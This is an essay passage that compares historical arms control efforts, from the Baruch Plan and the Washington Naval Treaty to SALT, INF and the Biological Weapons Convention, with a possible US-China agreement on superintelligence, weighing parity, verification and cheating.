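The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for the offer Aschenbrenner wants to make. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced the first version in March 1946. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) recount in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the committee thought inspection alone could not provide security, because inspectors would argue endlessly about which nuclear work was peaceful. It proposed that an international body control the uranium, starting at the mines. The financier Bernard Baruch added punishments that no country could veto and presented the plan to the United Nations in June.

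The United States would have kept its bombs until the new authority was working, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days by proposing that the Americans destroy their bombs within three months, with the details of control to follow. Each government wanted the other to go first, which is an example of the leader's commitment problem.

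But it is hard to say how much this mattered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two governments had mistrusted each other since early 1945 and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, about when Baruch presented his plan, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control.

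Aschenbrenner could also say that this lead was never decisive. The United States had only a handful of bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. As McGuire would predict, a country that expects to catch up refuses an agreement that would keep it in second place. But President Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer had given him good reasons to think they soon would. A lead-first plan requires Washington to know when it has won, and Truman badly misjudged how long his lead would last.

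The Washington Naval Treaty better supports the case for negotiating from strength. In 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference with a list of ships to scrap. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), he proposed that the United States give up 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons, Britain 23 ships totalling 583,000, and Japan 25 existing or planned ships totalling 449,000. The United States, which was in the lead, was therefore offering about 45 percent of the total tonnage to be given up. It eventually gave up 771,000 tons.

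Half of the American ships on the list were still under construction, so Hughes was partly trading away a potential lead, and one that the United States might not have paid for. According to the U.S. Navy's own history, voters in the United States, Britain, France and Italy were tired of military spending. Japan also had an expensive plan, which called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

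Japan accepted three battleships for every five American ones. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew Tokyo would settle for this, although its delegates were asking for more. In return, Japan got a ban on new fortifications, which Rauchway (2024) lists alongside the ratio in *Peace and Pacts*. The ban covered most American and British bases in the western Pacific. Without fortified bases there, a larger American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. So Japan, the side that was behind, agreed to be weaker overall because it could still defend itself at home.

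Japan also didn't have to rely much on American promises, since a scrapped battleship takes years to replace. A deal to destroy AI chips would have the same advantage, but a deal to pause training runs would not, because a laboratory can restart a paused run the same day.

The treaty lasted until Japan's leaders wanted a larger navy than it allowed. They had seized Manchuria in 1931, and by 1934 they were demanding naval parity with the United States and Britain. Their delegates walked out of a follow-up conference in London on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders raised no alarm because they were convinced they could win any new arms race. They were right, but their ability to outbuild Japan did not keep it in the treaty or stop it from attacking Pearl Harbor. In 1940 Congress voted for a fleet that Japan could never match, which probably strengthened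 the case in Tokyo for attacking while Japan still had a chance. Critics of the lead-first plan expect a desperate laggard to act in roughly this way.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest, and Aschenbrenner takes it as his model. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it worked because the superpowers made it central to their foreign policy, offering security guarantees to countries that complied and threatening those that didn't. South Africa still built nuclear weapons undetected.

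The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for restraining China. Inspectors have the right to search countries that don't have nuclear weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. Many of the countries that complied had a superpower to protect them, and China doesn't. They also note that a tenth nuclear power changes the balance far less than the first did. Cheating on a deal about superintelligence would change it more, because the country that cheated would be the first to have it.

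### Rough parity in the Cold War

"Parity" in 1972 meant that each side was ahead on something. SALT I froze the Soviet Union at about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles and the United States at 1,054, but the Americans had far more warheads because they had begun to put several on one missile. The two governments signed despite these differences, which is encouraging for China and the United States, whose chips and methods also differ greatly.

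The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement limited US and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added thousands of warheads without violating it. A treaty that caps training computation would leave a similar gap, because each side could still build more capable AI by improving its training methods.

The ABM Treaty, signed the same day, limited missile defences so that each side could still retaliate after a first strike. It is the textbook case of stability through parity, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage together. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the treaty less credit than most, citing the judgement that missile defences wouldn't have changed the balance anyway and noting that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

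The nuclear reductions that began in the late 1980s are the best evidence for building up arms first. In an essay summarised by Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, Kyle Balzer argues that American restraint in the 1960s and early 1970s only let the Soviets pull ahead, and that the American buildup that followed forced them to agree to serious limits. The INF Treaty fits this quite well. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in return for the United States destroying 846.

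But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, with a struggling economy and different ideas about security. The buildup also improved the United States' bargaining position, but it fell far short of giving it a decisive advantage, because both countries could still destroy each other throughout. So this episode supports having some leverage, as Beall wants, more than it supports waiting until the rival knows it has lost.

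I think a failed negotiation from the same years is more relevant to AI than any of the treaties. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to research missile shields. Gorbachev wanted to confine it to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. No such shield existed, but if the Americans had built one after both sides disarmed, they might have been able to defeat the Soviet Union.

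Reagan offered to share the missile shield technology. Gorbachev answered that he couldn't take this seriously from a country that wouldn't even sell him dairy equipment. China could doubt an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence for much the same reason, since the US restricts its access to chips. Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty a year later, after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the shield. He may have concluded that it was less of a threat than he had feared.

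### Parity, retaliation or satellites

Three changes could explain why the superpowers began to limit their weapons in 1972. Satellites let each side count the other's missiles, the Soviet Union had gained forces that would survive a first strike, and the two arsenals had become roughly equal.

Spy satellites alone weren't enough to bring about SALT I, which was signed in 1972, twelve years after the first American spy satellite returned its pictures. The effects of nuclear parity and of the ability to retaliate after a first strike are harder to separate, because the Soviet Union achieved both in the late 1960s.

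Other agreements give a little evidence about whether parity is necessary. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a modest deal doesn't require parity. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that treaty by saying that compliance was easy to see and neither side had much use for weapons in space. According to the Quincy Institute, New START, which later replaced START I, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's by then, so the two countries didn't have to be equal overall to accept equal limits.

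Both sides' secure ability to retaliate explains these cuts better, because extra warheads add little once each side has it. Aschenbrenner makes this point about the 1980s, and Emery-Xu and colleagues explain START the same way.

However, the United States and China have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, even though both have satellites and China has at least some ability to retaliate. China is building up from a much smaller force. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) compares this situation with the 1922 naval treaty. It concludes, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tripartite Arms Control*, that the political conditions that made agreement possible in 1922 no longer exist, and that the breakdown of the 1930s is a better guide to the present. A country that is behind but catching up may therefore refuse limits even when it could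 safely accept them.

James Cameron, a researcher at King's College London, doubts that the search for a stable balance fully explains US-Soviet arms control. He argues that Washington and Moscow also used it to protect their shared dominance against challenges that might have pulled them into a war. The United States and China could have a similar reason to agree on AI, because a deal could keep superintelligence away from everyone else. This motive is strongest when both are far ahead of other countries, and it depends little on the gap between them.

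### When a signatory cheats

Aschenbrenner's footnote on fragile agreements in Situational Awareness links to a paper with case studies of interwar disarmament, including the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty only partly fits his warning about rapid technological change, because no country won by secretly racing ahead and Japan gave two years' notice before leaving.

Navies did use other technology to get around the Washington Naval Treaty's limits. When they couldn't build more battleships, they built cruisers, and the treaty left out submarines altogether, as Legion Magazine's *A century of disarmament* points out. The treaty capped aircraft carriers but let Japan turn an unfinished battlecruiser into one, the *Akagi*, which later led the attack on Pearl Harbor.

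German air rearmament is a better example of breakout. The Versailles Treaty allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men and no air force, as Time recounts. Germany trained pilots in flying clubs and at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and could convert some civilian aircraft into bombers. It is similarly hard to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a banned model. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and he exaggerated its strength by telling visiting British ministers that it already matched theirs.

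The other powers therefore knew about the breach more than four years before the war. Britain sped up its rearmament and was building more aircraft than Germany by 1940, but nobody forced Germany to stop. Better inspectors wouldn't have helped much, because the failure was in the response. Rearmament also took years, since Germany needed factories and crews. If rearmament had taken only months, as Aschenbrenner expects with AI, Britain's response would have come far too late.

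The case is also evidence against having the leading side dictate terms. The Allies' advantage in 1919 was as great as any leader's in this section, and they had the right to send inspectors into Germany. But by 1935 they were no longer willing to enforce the limits, which Germany still resented.

The interwar record calls for some caution. Johnson, writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, warns that people often misapply or misunderstand it. Arms Control Wonk complains that critics of nuclear treaties keep citing interwar pacts, which failed because they left the reasons for war untouched. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) relays the historian John Jordan's case that the naval treaty served its signatories fairly well. On that view, the treaty achieved its purpose even though it did not prevent the Second World War.

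The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

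Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and the defection. In the hypothetical case where the two countries are level, a secret AI project needed 6 to 12 months. The convention had no inspectors, so an AI treaty with good ones should do better. But like this programme, AI research can take place in ordinary buildings and much of it has civilian uses.

The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban despite its parity with the United States, and even though cheating offered no decisive advantage. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The violation did limited damage because biological weapons added little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, governments had signed without any means of verification because they did not regard a violation as a critical threat.

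Satellites were much better at detecting large objects. In 1983 they spotted a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. Moscow denied the breach for six years before admitting it, but never finished the radar. Satellites could probably spot a very large data centre too, but a better training method would be hard to detect, as the anthrax laboratories were.

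### A weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Major powers did restrict biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. They also restricted missile defences and weapons in space, but these did not work well enough to be powerful.

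The naval treaty looks like a counterexample, since battleships were the strongest weapons at sea in 1922. It fits the finding if cruisers, submarines and aircraft count as substitutes, but then it is hard to think of a weapon that has none, and the finding becomes almost impossible to disprove. START also looks like a counterexample because it limited nuclear weapons themselves, though it only limited their number and left both sides with thousands.

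A narrower version of the finding seems safe. Major powers have capped the numbers of their best weapons and banned weapons they could do without, but they haven't agreed to stop developing a weapon that might defeat all the others. A limit on computing power therefore looks easier to achieve than a halt to development, provided both sides would still have all the AI they think they need.

Nuclear deterrence could substitute for superintelligence if missiles in submarines would keep a country safe from a rival with superintelligence. The country could then give up superintelligence roughly as nuclear powers gave up anthrax weapons. But Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat those missiles, and if he is right, such a deal has no precedent.

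The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI would level off. This leveling off is the most important feature of the weapons covered by SALT I and START that AI may lack. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that AI could reach a similar point if developers learn to make a class of powerful systems reliably safe, because the modest gains from going beyond that class might not be worth the risk.

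Emery-Xu and colleagues partly agree with the advocates of an early agreement. They think limits that inspectors can check may be easiest to adopt before either country pulls far ahead, because it is hard to offer a leader enough to give up its lead. But they warn that a cap could keep several rivals just short of a breakthrough, where each is most tempted to cheat. Their list of options includes an international monopoly, as in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, and they say it is too soon to tell which option is most feasible.

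Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between AI and the atomic bomb in 1946. Private companies develop most AI, the technology has already spread around the world, and its dangers are harder to picture than those of a weapon that had just destroyed two cities. Diplomats in 1946 also represented countries that had just won a war together. But they knew less about each other's societies than Americans and Chinese do now.

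Nine cases are too few to support firm conclusions, especially as six of them involve the same two superpowers. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they prefer studying how officials reasoned to drawing conclusions from that outcome. The lack of a precedent for a halt is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Baruch Plan and Reykjavik are probably the two most serious attempts by great powers to give up a weapon of this importance. Both failed, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if each attempt had an even chance of success.
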